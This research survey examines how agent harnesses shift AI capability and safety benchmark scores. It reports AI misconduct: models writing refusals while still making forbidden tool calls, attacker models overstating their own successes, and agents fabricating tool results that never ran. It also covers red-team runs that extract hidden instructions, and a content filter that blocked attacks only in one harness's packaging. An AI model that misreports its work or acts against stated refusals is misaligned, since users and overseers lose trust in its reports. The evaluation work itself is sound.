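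*Meta-Harness* (2026) describes an automatic search for better harness code. In its results, the gap between two models was much larger than the gain from a better harness. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, the search found a harness that scored 37.6%, against 35.5% for the best earlier one and 29.8% for Mini-SWE-Agent. For Claude Opus 4.6, it found one that scored 76.4%. Haiku gained about 8 points over its Mini-SWE-Agent score but was still about 39 points behind Opus. The researchers also tried to reproduce the only higher Opus 4.6 score, 81.8%, using public code from the team that reported it. They couldn't, probably because the published harness lacked part of what produced the score.

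Two other comparisons found much smaller effects on the score. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For a given model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each harness also had a typical way of failing that was the same for both models. OpenHands runs tended to fail at checking the work or hit the turn limit, while OpenCode runs tended to sit in idle loops until time ran out.

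The small gaps in pass rate might widen under a tighter token budget. If one harness uses 40 times as many tokens as another to solve the same task, a low token limit will cut off far more of its runs. The same two harnesses could then have similar pass rates in a lab with a high limit and very different ones in a lab with a low limit.

The other comparison comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. Its earlier tests had indicated that the companies' own harnesses were probably no better than METR's generic ones. A follow-up, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and found that neither product beat METR's default harnesses. One of those simply lets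 the model act, see the result and act again. Opus 4.5 had gained 9.5 points from Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, so a harness can help a model on one test and not on another.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data on 18 models and found that, after allowing for cost and benchmark, the harness explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. In the strongest cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. But they measured most of these effects against a single baseline, the generalist harness, and they point out that many of the same harnesses would look far better against a baseline with no tools. Most of the harnesses also ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good harness from an easy test.

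The findings conflict less when working harnesses are considered separately from faulty ones. A harness that drops calls, contradicts the benchmark's instructions or lacks a tool that the task needs can lower a model's score by dozens of points. Between two harnesses that both work, scores often differ by less than ten points, and much of the remaining difference is in cost. Ten points is easily enough to reverse the ranking of closely matched models, but rarely enough to make a weak model look like a strong one.

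### When the harness does the model's work

So far, the harness has mostly limited the model's performance. It can also do so much of the task that the score no longer depends on the model.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case from their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The benchmark asks an agent to collect trade records from a simulated data service that sometimes fails. The agent must fetch every page, retry after errors, remove duplicates, drop the rows that hold totals, and submit a clean set. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 on the published leaderboard, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

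On one task, two unrelated open models, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 70 billion, got exactly the same scores on every repetition because the harness did all the difficult parts. It retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed the duplicates and totals, and submitted the result. The models only filled in a few blanks, such as which query to run.

A separate fault was that the grading never compared the records with the right answer. It checked the format of the submission and whether the agent's report matched its own data. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with tidy documentation scored 0.648.

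Fixing only the harness or only the grading would have hidden the other problem. The researchers showed this by running seven models through all four combinations of old and new harness and old and new grading. In the old harness, all seven models submitted identical data, so they tied even under the new grading. In the new harness, where the model had to do everything, the old grading gave Llama 3.3 70B a score of 0.523 for entirely wrong submissions. The scores separated properly only with both repairs. In a larger run with eight models, they ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 down to 0 for two of the open models.

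Those zeros may be misleading, because removing help can also distort a score. When the harness handled the paging and wrote the final file, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records. When Llama had to write out the whole cleaned set itself, it submitted nothing. Its zero reflects a failure to copy out data, which the harness could reasonably have done, and doesn't measure how well Llama copes with a faulty service.

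The researchers' rule for avoiding both mistakes is to list the decisions a benchmark claims to measure and check that the harness leaves them all to the model. If it doesn't, the evaluator can either return those decisions to the model or describe the score as belonging to the whole system. The rule leaves some judgement to the evaluator. For a company buying a data-collection service, a harness that retries failed requests is a good product, and 97.5 is a fair score for it.

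They also checked τ-bench, a widely used test of simulated customer service, and found its grading sound. But one model's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by up to 0.267 across the four harnesses that come with the benchmark. The choice of harness explained 2.9% of the variance and the choice of model 0.8%. That ordering is tentative because each combination of model and harness was tested on only 15 tasks. Noise and differences between tasks explained far more of the variance than either choice.

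A harness can also contain the answers. After paying for the runs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that a harness supplied with τ-bench included real test questions among its worked examples, so they dropped that harness's results. Comparing models within it would not have exposed the leak, since every model had the same help.

### Looking for the most a model can do

When evaluators test for a dangerous ability, they usually want to know the most a model could do with a skilled user. Researchers call the work of bringing this out elicitation, which includes better prompts, better tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training. A poor harness is a bigger problem in these tests than on a coding leaderboard, because someone may build a better one after the model's release.

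In 2024, METR tried to measure how much further training and a better harness raise a model's score. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, system administration, research and reasoning. In the same basic harness, the raw model scored 5%, and the version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools scored 30%. METR then put considerable effort into improving the harness. It added tools for browsing and editing files, and had the model propose eight actions at each step so that a second model, trained on human ratings, could pick the best. The score rose to 38%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. Two popular public harnesses produced noticeably lower scores than METR's basic one.

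Google's Project Naptime, from the same year, is the usual example of the opposite. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark had tested whether models could find inputs that trigger memory errors in small programs. The model had to give a single answer from the source code, without writing out any reasoning. Meta's researchers concluded that models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test was unrealistically hard. They built a harness that let the model reason, browse the code, run scripts, use a debugger and have its answers checked automatically. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tasks and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another.

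Those headline figures combine the effect of tools with the effect of up to 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand also ran the original prompt repeatedly, which allows a fairer comparison. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo:

| | Original prompt, 1 try | Original prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

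The second row uses a version of the tasks that detects crashes more reliably and removes an unintended shortcut the two researchers had found. For buffer overflows, the new harness accounted for most of the gain even on a single try. For the harder tasks, it added only 0.06 on the first try. Its main benefit there was to make further tries more useful. Going from one try to 20 raised the score by 0.23 in Naptime, but by only 0.06 with the original prompt.

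Weaker models gained less from it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on buffer overflows, with 20 tries, went from 0.19 to 0.21. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 0.26, and then 0.72 when the researchers added a sentence saying that the program had a vulnerability and the task was to exploit it. The original prompt had left this out, so much of the model's apparent inability came from an incomplete description of the task.

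METR and Project Zero reached different conclusions largely because they used different baselines. METR's basic harness already let the model reason, run commands and see the results, while Project Zero's baseline, CyberSecEval 2, allowed none of that. Gundlach and colleagues describe this baseline problem, and it suggests that most of the gain from elicitation comes from the first few sensible steps. But both studies used models that are now far behind, so neither can show how much a good harness adds to a 2026 model's hacking ability.

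Gundlach and colleagues recommend measuring a model's maximum performance by running it in several harnesses and taking the best result. This is reasonable, but it inflates the score a little. On a 50-task test with a true success rate of about 50%, a single score is typically off by about 7 points by chance. If three harnesses are equally good, the best of their three scores will be about 6 points too high on average. For a dangerous ability, overestimating is safer than underestimating, and running the winning harness again on new tasks would remove the bias.

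### One attack test, two harnesses

In 2026, the cybersecurity company Lasso Security published a direct comparison of two harnesses, the open-source deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Lasso has a commercial interest in customers worrying about this, but the design was careful. Five models acted as attackers against simulated applications in finance, law, healthcare, customer support and education. Each model tried 20 missions, such as getting the application to reveal confidential information, five times in each harness. According to TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026), the prompt, the targets and the one tool the attackers were told to use stayed the same throughout the 1,000 runs.

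On average, the two harnesses performed almost identically. But *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports many cases in which one harness completed attacks that the other failed entirely with the same model. With only five tries per mission, chance alone would produce a good number of these cases. If every try had a 25% chance of success, roughly the actual average, one harness would succeed at least once and the other never in about 36 of the 100 pairings of a model with a mission. Missions vary in difficulty, so the number expected from chance is probably lower, but it isn't close to zero.

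The results for individual models are more convincing. According to Underhill, Claude Sonnet 5 did almost equally well in both harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar totals in both, but it extracted hidden instructions more often in one and produced harmful content more often in the other. Kimi K2.6 won 22 times in deepagents, where its attacks lasted 14.3 turns on average. In the Claude Agent SDK it won once, and its attacks lasted a single turn. That harness uses Anthropic's message format, so Kimi's messages had to pass through a translation layer, which ended the runs early. A tester who had used only the Claude Agent SDK would have reported that Kimi K2.6 was a very weak attacker.

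Kimi's lost wins should have pulled down the SDK's average, so other models, probably including GPT-5.4, must have made up for most of them. On four missions, a content filter on the cloud service that hosted the models blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks when they came from deepagents, but none when they came from the SDK. The two harnesses packaged the same prompt differently, and the filter reacted to the packaging. Neither the filtering nor the translation fault reflects a model's skill at attacking, and their effects partly cancelled out in the overall average.

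Lasso also attributes some of the differences, including DeepSeek's, to the layout of the prompt. In deepagents, about 7,000 characters of the harness's own instructions came after the attacker's instructions, while the SDK put most of its material in the tool descriptions. The explanation is plausible, but the two harnesses differed in too many other ways for this test to show that it is right. To confirm it, Lasso would need to move that text within one harness and change nothing else.

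The attackers often misjudged their own results. Of the 303 successes they claimed, 155 were failures, and they missed 30 attacks that had worked. If Lasso had relied on their reports, it would have published a success rate of about 42% instead of the true 25%. The attackers overstated their successes in both harnesses, by a factor of between 1.5 and nearly 2, so switching harnesses would not have exposed the error. Lasso's engineer Michael Sromin recommends planting a secret string in the target and checking whether the attacker obtained it, so that the score doesn't depend on the attacker's own judgment.

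## Can the same model look safe in one harness and unsafe in another?

Lasso kept the targets fixed, changed the harness and measured how well models attack. Researchers have also changed the harness in safety tests, where the score is supposed to describe what a model tends to do. The most thorough comparison is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (David Gringras, Harvard University, February 2026, revised October 2026). Two of its three harnesses barely changed the average safety score, but the scores of individual models shifted a lot.

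### Three harnesses, one set of questions

Gringras asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the same questions with and without a harness, and analysed 60,112 answers. Before collecting data, Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and a rule that effects within 2 percentage points would count as negligible.

The questions came from four sets, the first three of them multiple choice. BBQ describes people from different social groups and tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. In the sycophancy set, users describe themselves and ask for an opinion, and the model loses points for telling them what they probably want to hear. The fourth set, drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench, mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, and a model should refuse only the harmful ones.

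| Harness | How it works | Safe answers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The question goes straight to the model | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | The model can reason and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text | 75.1% | -0.8 |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the draft answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% | -0.8 |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and then combines the answers | 68.6% | -7.3 |

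ReAct and the multi-agent harness stayed within the 2-point margin. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 each lost about 15 points under map-reduce, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro each gained just under 1 point.

The ReAct result is weaker evidence than it looks. The harness called the model again only if the model used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of runs. Each of the other runs was a single reply to a slightly different prompt, so these runs provide little evidence about agents that search the web or edit files.

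### How a split question loses its answers

Suppose a BBQ-style question reads, "A retired teacher and a student were waiting outside a shop. Who couldn't work the phone app?" The options are the teacher, the student and "can't be determined". The last is correct because the passage doesn't include that information.

A map-reduce harness first asks the model to break this question into sub-questions. One might be "Which age group has more trouble with phone apps?" The harness sends that sub-question to the model as a new request, without the three options. "Older people" is a reasonable answer. The final request contains the original question, the options and the collected answers, and the model may pick the teacher. If it does, the run counts as biased, even though every step was fairly sensible.

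Gringras logged 423 of these intermediate requests and found recognisable answer options in only 8, although half of the original questions had them. On ambiguous BBQ questions, DeepSeek's rate of biased answers rose from 2.7% to 28.9% with map-reduce.

To test whether the missing options were to blame, Gringras added them back to every intermediate request, with a note to take them into account. Five models answered 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA:

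| Model | Safe answers, no harness | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across all five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. The note also changed the prompt, so the options may not account for all of the recovery. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to have caused the loss, because when models reasoned at length about an intact question, their accuracy changed by between -0.4 and +5.5 points.

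Map-reduce seems to have done more than turn a multiple-choice test into an open-ended one. In another of Gringras's experiments, five models answered 220 matched questions in both formats. Safety scores were higher on the open-ended versions, by 5 points on BBQ, 6 on TruthfulQA and 20 on sycophancy, so removing the options alone should have raised scores under map-reduce.

A more likely explanation is that map-reduce mixes the two formats. The model has to choose a letter at the end, using notes it wrote without seeing the choices. Gringras leaves the cause open, partly because the format experiment always showed the model the whole question.

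The gap between formats is hard to interpret because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open-ended ones. But it is large enough to change which model looks best. In multiple choice, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often, 57% of the time, compared with 42% for Opus 4.6. In open-ended answers, Opus 4.6 led with 75%, compared with 60% for GPT-5.2.

### Why the effect can go either way

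Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points. But the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4.

The content of the sub-questions may explain much of this. Suppose a user says they are a lifelong conservative and asks whether the government should be smaller. If the sub-questions leave out the self-description, the model answers them without a stated political view to agree with. But if a sub-question is about what a conservative would value here, the notes will lean towards the user's view before the model makes the final choice.

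Gringras searched the sub-questions for keywords about the user's politics, values and opinions, and found them in 50% of Opus's items and 26% of Llama's. Opus gave non-sycophantic answers to 46% of items without these mentions, close to its score without a harness, and to 19% of items with them. Llama's figures were 36% and 12%. The search was exploratory, and some topics may prompt both mentions of the user's views and sycophantic answers, so the result doesn't prove that one causes the other.

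A lower BBQ score doesn't always mean more prejudice, either. The multi-agent harness includes a critic that checks for biased answers, among other faults. In this harness, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on ambiguous questions but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage gives the answer. The models had probably become too ready to answer "can't be determined".

Gringras found further support for this by running six models through four-call chains that differed only in their instructions. A strong instruction to check for bias lowered every model's BBQ score, by 2 to 22 points. A strong instruction to check for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 19 points. Second-guessing lowers scores when the plain answer is often right, as in BBQ, and raises them when the obvious answer is usually wrong, as in TruthfulQA.

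Map-reduce raised the score on the refusal questions by 8.4 points, but three quarters of the requests in the set are harmless, so a model can gain a lot just by refusing less. GPT-5.2 went from refusing 57% of the harmless requests to 37%, which is an improvement. But Llama 4 went from refusing 94% of the harmful requests to 83%, which is a loss for anyone worried mainly about misuse.

### Harnesses that let models act

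Gringras's models only answered questions, but tests of agents that carry out tasks have found larger differences between harnesses. *HarnessRisk* (2026) reports that switching harness changed the success rate of attacks on the same model by more than a factor of four. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in one harness, and MiniMax M3 was the safest in two others.

*AgentCanary* (2026) used identical tasks and the same judge in three harnesses. Security scores varied by up to 15 points across harnesses, and no harness was best for every model. One harness's stricter tool permissions contributed to a lower score for DeepSeek, because the model's exploratory calls failed early and left more runs unfinished.

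Some of the differences come from how much an agent does. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) finds that GPT-5.4 completed more work in Codex than in the open-source harness OpenClaw but scored lower on safety because it took many more actions. Other differences come from the harness's safeguards. *ClawsBench* (2026) traces a gap in unsafe actions in Google's Gemini CLI to safety checks that fail open, meaning an action can go ahead when a check doesn't work.

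A harness can also require the model to look up the rules it must follow. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules in five harnesses. Qwen3.8-flash-next scored highest of the four when a reviewer checked its work, handling 93.6% of cases correctly, but lowest when it had to search for the bank's policy, at 82.1%. A model may break a rule only because it never looked it up. The overall evidence that harnesses affected the four models differently was only suggestive (p = 0.07), and one model's results hardly changed across harnesses.

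### Refusing in words while making the call

An agent can write a refusal to the user and still make the forbidden tool call. A test that checks only the text would count this as safe.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often this happens. They gave six models mocked tools for work in fields such as finance, law and drug research, and asked for things the rules forbade, such as patients' records. They called a run safe in text if the final message contained a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the tools' results. They called it safe in tool calls if the model attempted no forbidden call. A "GAP" case is safe in text but unsafe in tool calls. The table shows GAP cases as a percentage of all runs with a forbidden request, under three system prompts:

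| Model | Neutral | Safety reminder | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

With the safety reminder, there were 219 cases, about 5% of runs. The paper's most striking figure, 79%, is a share of refusals rather than of all runs. GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs when the prompt encouraged it to use tools, and in 211 of those it had also attempted a forbidden call. Those 211 runs are the 28% in the table. For Claude, the corresponding share of refusals was 7%.

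Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but their scoring is based only on the last message, after all the tool calls have finished. A model could query a database, see patients' names in the result and then decline to pass them on. That is better than handing over the names, although in a real system the query would already have run. They acknowledge that they can't always distinguish this case from one in which the model refuses and acts anyway.

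Comparisons between models are also difficult because some models rarely use tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, against 21% to 33% for the others. But in 74% of its runs it called no tools. Every model was safe in only 11% to 24% of the runs where it called at least one tool. This second comparison may understate Claude's safety, since calling no tools was a good response to these requests. But avoiding tools isn't always a sign of caution. DeepSeek's share of safe runs rose from 21% to 50% when the prompt *encouraged* tool use, mostly because it made fewer calls of every kind.

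A later study, *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), makes the ordering problem less serious. It gave seven small open models a tool for fetching a web page and asked them to use the page for something harmful. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn, so a change of mind after reading the page is an unlikely explanation. The share ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 47% for Mistral-Nemo. These rates may not carry over to more harmful actions or to leading models, because fetching a page is much milder than exporting patients' records and the largest model tested has only 12 billion parameters.

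### What a chat score says about an agent

Most safety scores come from chat, but a model that refuses a harmful request in chat can still make an unsafe call when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched requests, once in plain chat and once with tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call with tools. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat and had the highest failure rate. Command R 7B refused 67% and had the lowest, but largely because it seldom called tools. Every call it did make in response to a harmful request was unsafe.

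The tools weren't the only difference between the two versions. The requests with tools also named specific tools to use, which may have encouraged the models to comply. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt cut the failure rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

A model that seems to refuse a harmful request in chat may only lack the means to carry it out. A chatbot asked to pull a patient's file, for example, may reply that it has no access to medical records, and a database tool would remove that obstacle. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a reply as a refusal only if the model objects to the harm. A chat test that counts every "I can't" as a refusal will overstate how cautious the same model will be as an agent.

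*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) finds that models that work with images refuse harmful requests less often when they use tools. This seems to be partly because accumulating tool results make the harmful intent less prominent. When the harness repeated the original request and image just before the final answer, the models regained some of their caution.

A model that resists most attacks on its own may not resist them inside a harness. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), an automated attack that adapts to the model's replies succeeded on 2% of harmful requests to GPT-5.5 on its own, and on 38% to 60% inside harnesses built for scientific work. When harmful requests were made without the attack, some harnesses made the model more compliant, while others had little effect or made it less compliant.

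Chat safety can still carry over to agents. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on 80 written refusals that contained no tool calls. In three models, harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 61 points, and the models still used the tool for nearly all harmless requests. In the other four, the training damaged ordinary tool use, so their results are hard to interpret. A good chat score is therefore some evidence that a model recognises harmful requests and may decline to act on them. But it doesn't measure how often an agent will make forbidden calls, and it is a poor basis for ranking agents.

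Counting only tool calls can also make a model look safer than it is. Mistral-7B called the web tool for just 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. But when it didn't call the tool, it gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time. When both routes are counted, it had the third-highest rate of harmful responses.

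## When does an output count as an attempted action?

In the propensity test where an agent must free up disk space but keep the audit log, the agent might announce that it will delete the log, write a call that the parser drops, or issue a valid call that fails because the file is locked. The log survives in all three cases, so whether the agent "attempted" even this single deletion depends on the scoring rule.

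### From a stated intention to a missing file

An evaluator could draw the line at any of six points:

| A run counts when | Evidence of capability | Evidence of propensity | How the rule errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model states an intention | Almost none | Weak, since the model may not follow through | Counts empty announcements and misses models that act without comment |
| The model plans the steps | Some, if the steps would work | Moderate, though a model may plan an option and then reject it | Depends on how much of the reasoning the evaluator can read |
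| The model writes something like a call | Some knowledge of the tool | Strong, because this output normally triggers the action | Counts calls that the model only quotes or gives as examples |
| The model issues a valid call | Correct use of the tool | Strong | Makes a model that formats calls badly look restrained |
| The call runs | Little more than a valid call | Strong if it runs, weak if it doesn't | Credits the model with restraint that came from an approver or filter |
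| The intended effect occurs | Strong | Strong if it occurs, weak if it doesn't | Misses every failed attempt |

In an invented example, an evaluator runs the audit log test 100 times. In 30 runs, the model says it will delete the log or plans to, and in 22 it writes a call to do so. The parser accepts 18 of those calls. A human approver rejects three, so the harness executes 15. Six of these delete the log, and the other nine fail because they have the wrong path or lack permission. Every run that reaches one stage has also gone through the earlier ones.

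The evaluator could now report an "attempt rate" of 30%, 22%, 18%, 15% or 6%, depending on the counting rule. With 100 runs, the sampling error range is about 3% to 12% for the lowest figure and 22% to 40% for the highest, so the choice of rule affects the result more than chance does.

I would use 22% to support the claim that the model is inclined to delete logs it should keep, provided that someone has read the four unparsed calls and confirmed that they weren't just examples. The 30% figure is more useful to someone building a monitor that reads the model's text, because the monitor would have something to flag in 30 runs, although no call followed in eight of them. The relevant figure for judging the approver is three rejections out of 18 valid calls.

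The 6% figure describes how often this product loses the log, and it could change without any change in the model. If an engineer repaired the parser and the four lost calls fared like the other 18, the product would lose about seven logs instead of six.

The six successes also show that the model can delete the log, but they are a poor measure of how reliably it can, because the model was told not to delete it.

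The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. A second model might write only ten calls, all of which parse and run, and eight of which delete the log. It would try to delete the log less than half as often as the first model but do more damage. A leaderboard based on effects would rank the first model as safer because more of its calls fail, and that advantage could disappear with the next version.

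A model may call a tool without announcing it, or refuse in words while making the call, so an evaluator has to count each of these stages separately.

### Attempts and effects with a safeguard in place

Cartagena and Teixeira scored forbidden calls before any safeguard could block them. They ran the same requests with and without software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. The software had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. The largest difference for any model was 4.5 points, but the samples were too small to reliably detect differences below about 10 points.

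With a neutral prompt, however, the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then revealed personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. Someone who counted effects would conclude that the safeguard worked, while someone who counted attempts would conclude that it hadn't changed the models. Both can be right, because the first conclusion is about the whole system and the second is about the models' inclinations.

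*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) uses a simulated bank to argue that counting only the violations that take effect hides attempted ones. Two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, were allowed to make transfers of up to $1,000 but not to split larger ones. One version of the bank blocked violations, and the other let them through. On prompts that required some arithmetic, the researchers report an attempt rate of 82% and an effect rate of 41% for Llama. They conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions.

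But 41 is exactly half of 82, and the 100 runs behind these figures seem to be split evenly between the two versions of the bank. If so, Llama broke the rules equally often in both, and the effect rate is lower only because half the runs couldn't succeed. The distinction between attempts and effects is still sound, but the experiment's design would explain the size of this gap.

In one of their examples, the model was asked to move $2,000 and made two transfers of $1,000. Each transfer was within the limit, but together they broke the rule against splitting transfers. Scoring each call separately would have recorded no attempt.

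### What benchmarks count

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents would carry out 110 openly malicious tasks with mocked tools. One task is to find a forger and order a fake passport. For this task, the grading code checks whether the model called the right three tools in the right order and emailed the right address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. A run that meets some of the criteria gets partial credit.

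The resulting harm score depends on both a model's willingness and its competence. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of requests and scored 82.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. But on harmless versions of the tasks, GPT-4o scored only 89.9% when it didn't refuse, so even a fully willing model would lose points for mistakes. The researchers wanted the score to reflect competence because an attack that makes a model compliant but incoherent is less worrying than one that leaves its skills intact. They call the tasks "proxies" for harm, since mocked tools are easier to use than real ones.

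Checking the content of a tool call can prevent false alarms. When asked to post something encouraging self-harm, GPT-4o sometimes called the posting tool but wrote a post discouraging self-harm. A rule based only on the tool's name would count that call as a harmful act.

Rules that check a call's arguments also produce false alarms. Gupta and colleagues used 20 fixed rules, one of which flags words such as "bypass" or "contraindicated" in a call. A careful note that a drug is contraindicated could presumably trigger it. The 20 rules flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs with tools, depending on the model.

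In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, the rate on legitimate requests was 3.8% overall and 14.2% for DeepSeek. In one case, DeepSeek had to check a single setting and found it, but then made another call without naming a setting. That call was forbidden because it requested the entire configuration, including its secrets, but there is no sign that the model was trying to obtain them.

Other benchmarks look for changes in the environment. *OSGuard* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, includes a task to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history. The run fails if the agent also deletes other entries. Anyone can check this by comparing the history before and after the run, without interpreting what the agent meant.

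*BeSafe-Bench* (2026) also counts only executed actions that lead to observable changes, but it combines fixed rules with a model's judgement because rules can't cover every outcome. Counting only observable changes could miss harm that leaves the environment as it was, such as when an agent reads a patient's file without permission.

*BARC-Bench* (2026) gives agents ordinary requests that would cross a safety boundary if carried out carelessly. A run is unsafe if the agent takes any harmful action, even if it later stops and asks the user. The main score is the share of tasks on which all five attempts are safe, which magnifies the effect of the choice of threshold. If the model in the invented example had the same violation rate on every task and each attempt were independent, 73% of tasks would pass with a 6% violation rate, but only 29% with a 22% rate.

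The rate also depends on which runs are included. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) plants malicious content in phone apps and counts both partial and completed harmful actions. It excludes runs in which the agent is too weak to reach the planted content. In the audit log example, if 40 of the 100 runs had never reached the folder containing the log, excluding them would raise the rate of written calls from 22% (22 of 100) to 37% (22 of 60).

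The effect of incompetence is especially clear in Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*. They showed phone agents a risky moment, such as a subscription page that appears while the agent is trying to download a song, and asked for the next action. Asking the user before paying is safe, and tapping the subscribe button is unsafe. Tapping somewhere irrelevant is neither. These are the results for three of the eight models:

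| Model | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |

AutoGLM made a safe choice in only 19% of cases, but it looks almost as safe as Opus if only unsafe actions are counted, because it was harmless 90.5% of the time. Excluding useless actions, 88% of Opus's choices were safe, compared with 67% of AutoGLM's and 60% of Kimi's. This comparison still isn't entirely fair, because AutoGLM may have managed to act mainly on the easier screens.

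### Results from tools that never ran

An evaluator who reads only the final answer can also count actions that never happened. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined how often agents report a tool's result when no tool has run. The tasks involved simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Across 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3, a small open model. These are low estimates because the rule used to find fabrications missed about a third of those a model judge flagged.

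The harness caused much of the problem. If a message contained a line marked as the final answer, the harness ended the run without carrying out any action in that message. In 462 of the 469 runs of commercial models without an executed call, the model had written both an action and a final answer. So most of these models wrote something like a call, then made up the result before the harness could run it. Stopping the model's output right after the action would have prevented many of these fabrications. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its native format for tool calls.

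Simulated tools don't seem to be the main cause of fabrication. In a smaller experiment with four OpenAI models, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Gurram wrote a program called a validator to score the runs. It reads the record of what happened and checks whether the agent called the right tools, whether the arguments that ran were correct, whether any changes were the right ones, and whether the values in the answer match what the correct calls return. This is possible because the simulated tools give the same result for the same arguments. The calendar is an exception, so there the validator uses the results the agent received.

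The older scoring method looked for words from a reference text in the answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with this method and 5.6% with the validator on the same 306 runs. The model ran no tools in 94% of those runs, but its invented weather reports passed the older test because they named the right city.

A panel of three language models gave Gemini 29.4%, still far too high. The panel also missed most of the effect of a deliberate error. When Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first call, for example by swapping London for Manchester, the share of wrong outcomes rose by 22 points according to the validator but by 2.5 points according to the panel.

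The judges had to compare each answer with a reference that only described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and didn't contain the right temperature. A judge that could read the tool results might have done much better, so these results don't show that language models make bad judges in general.

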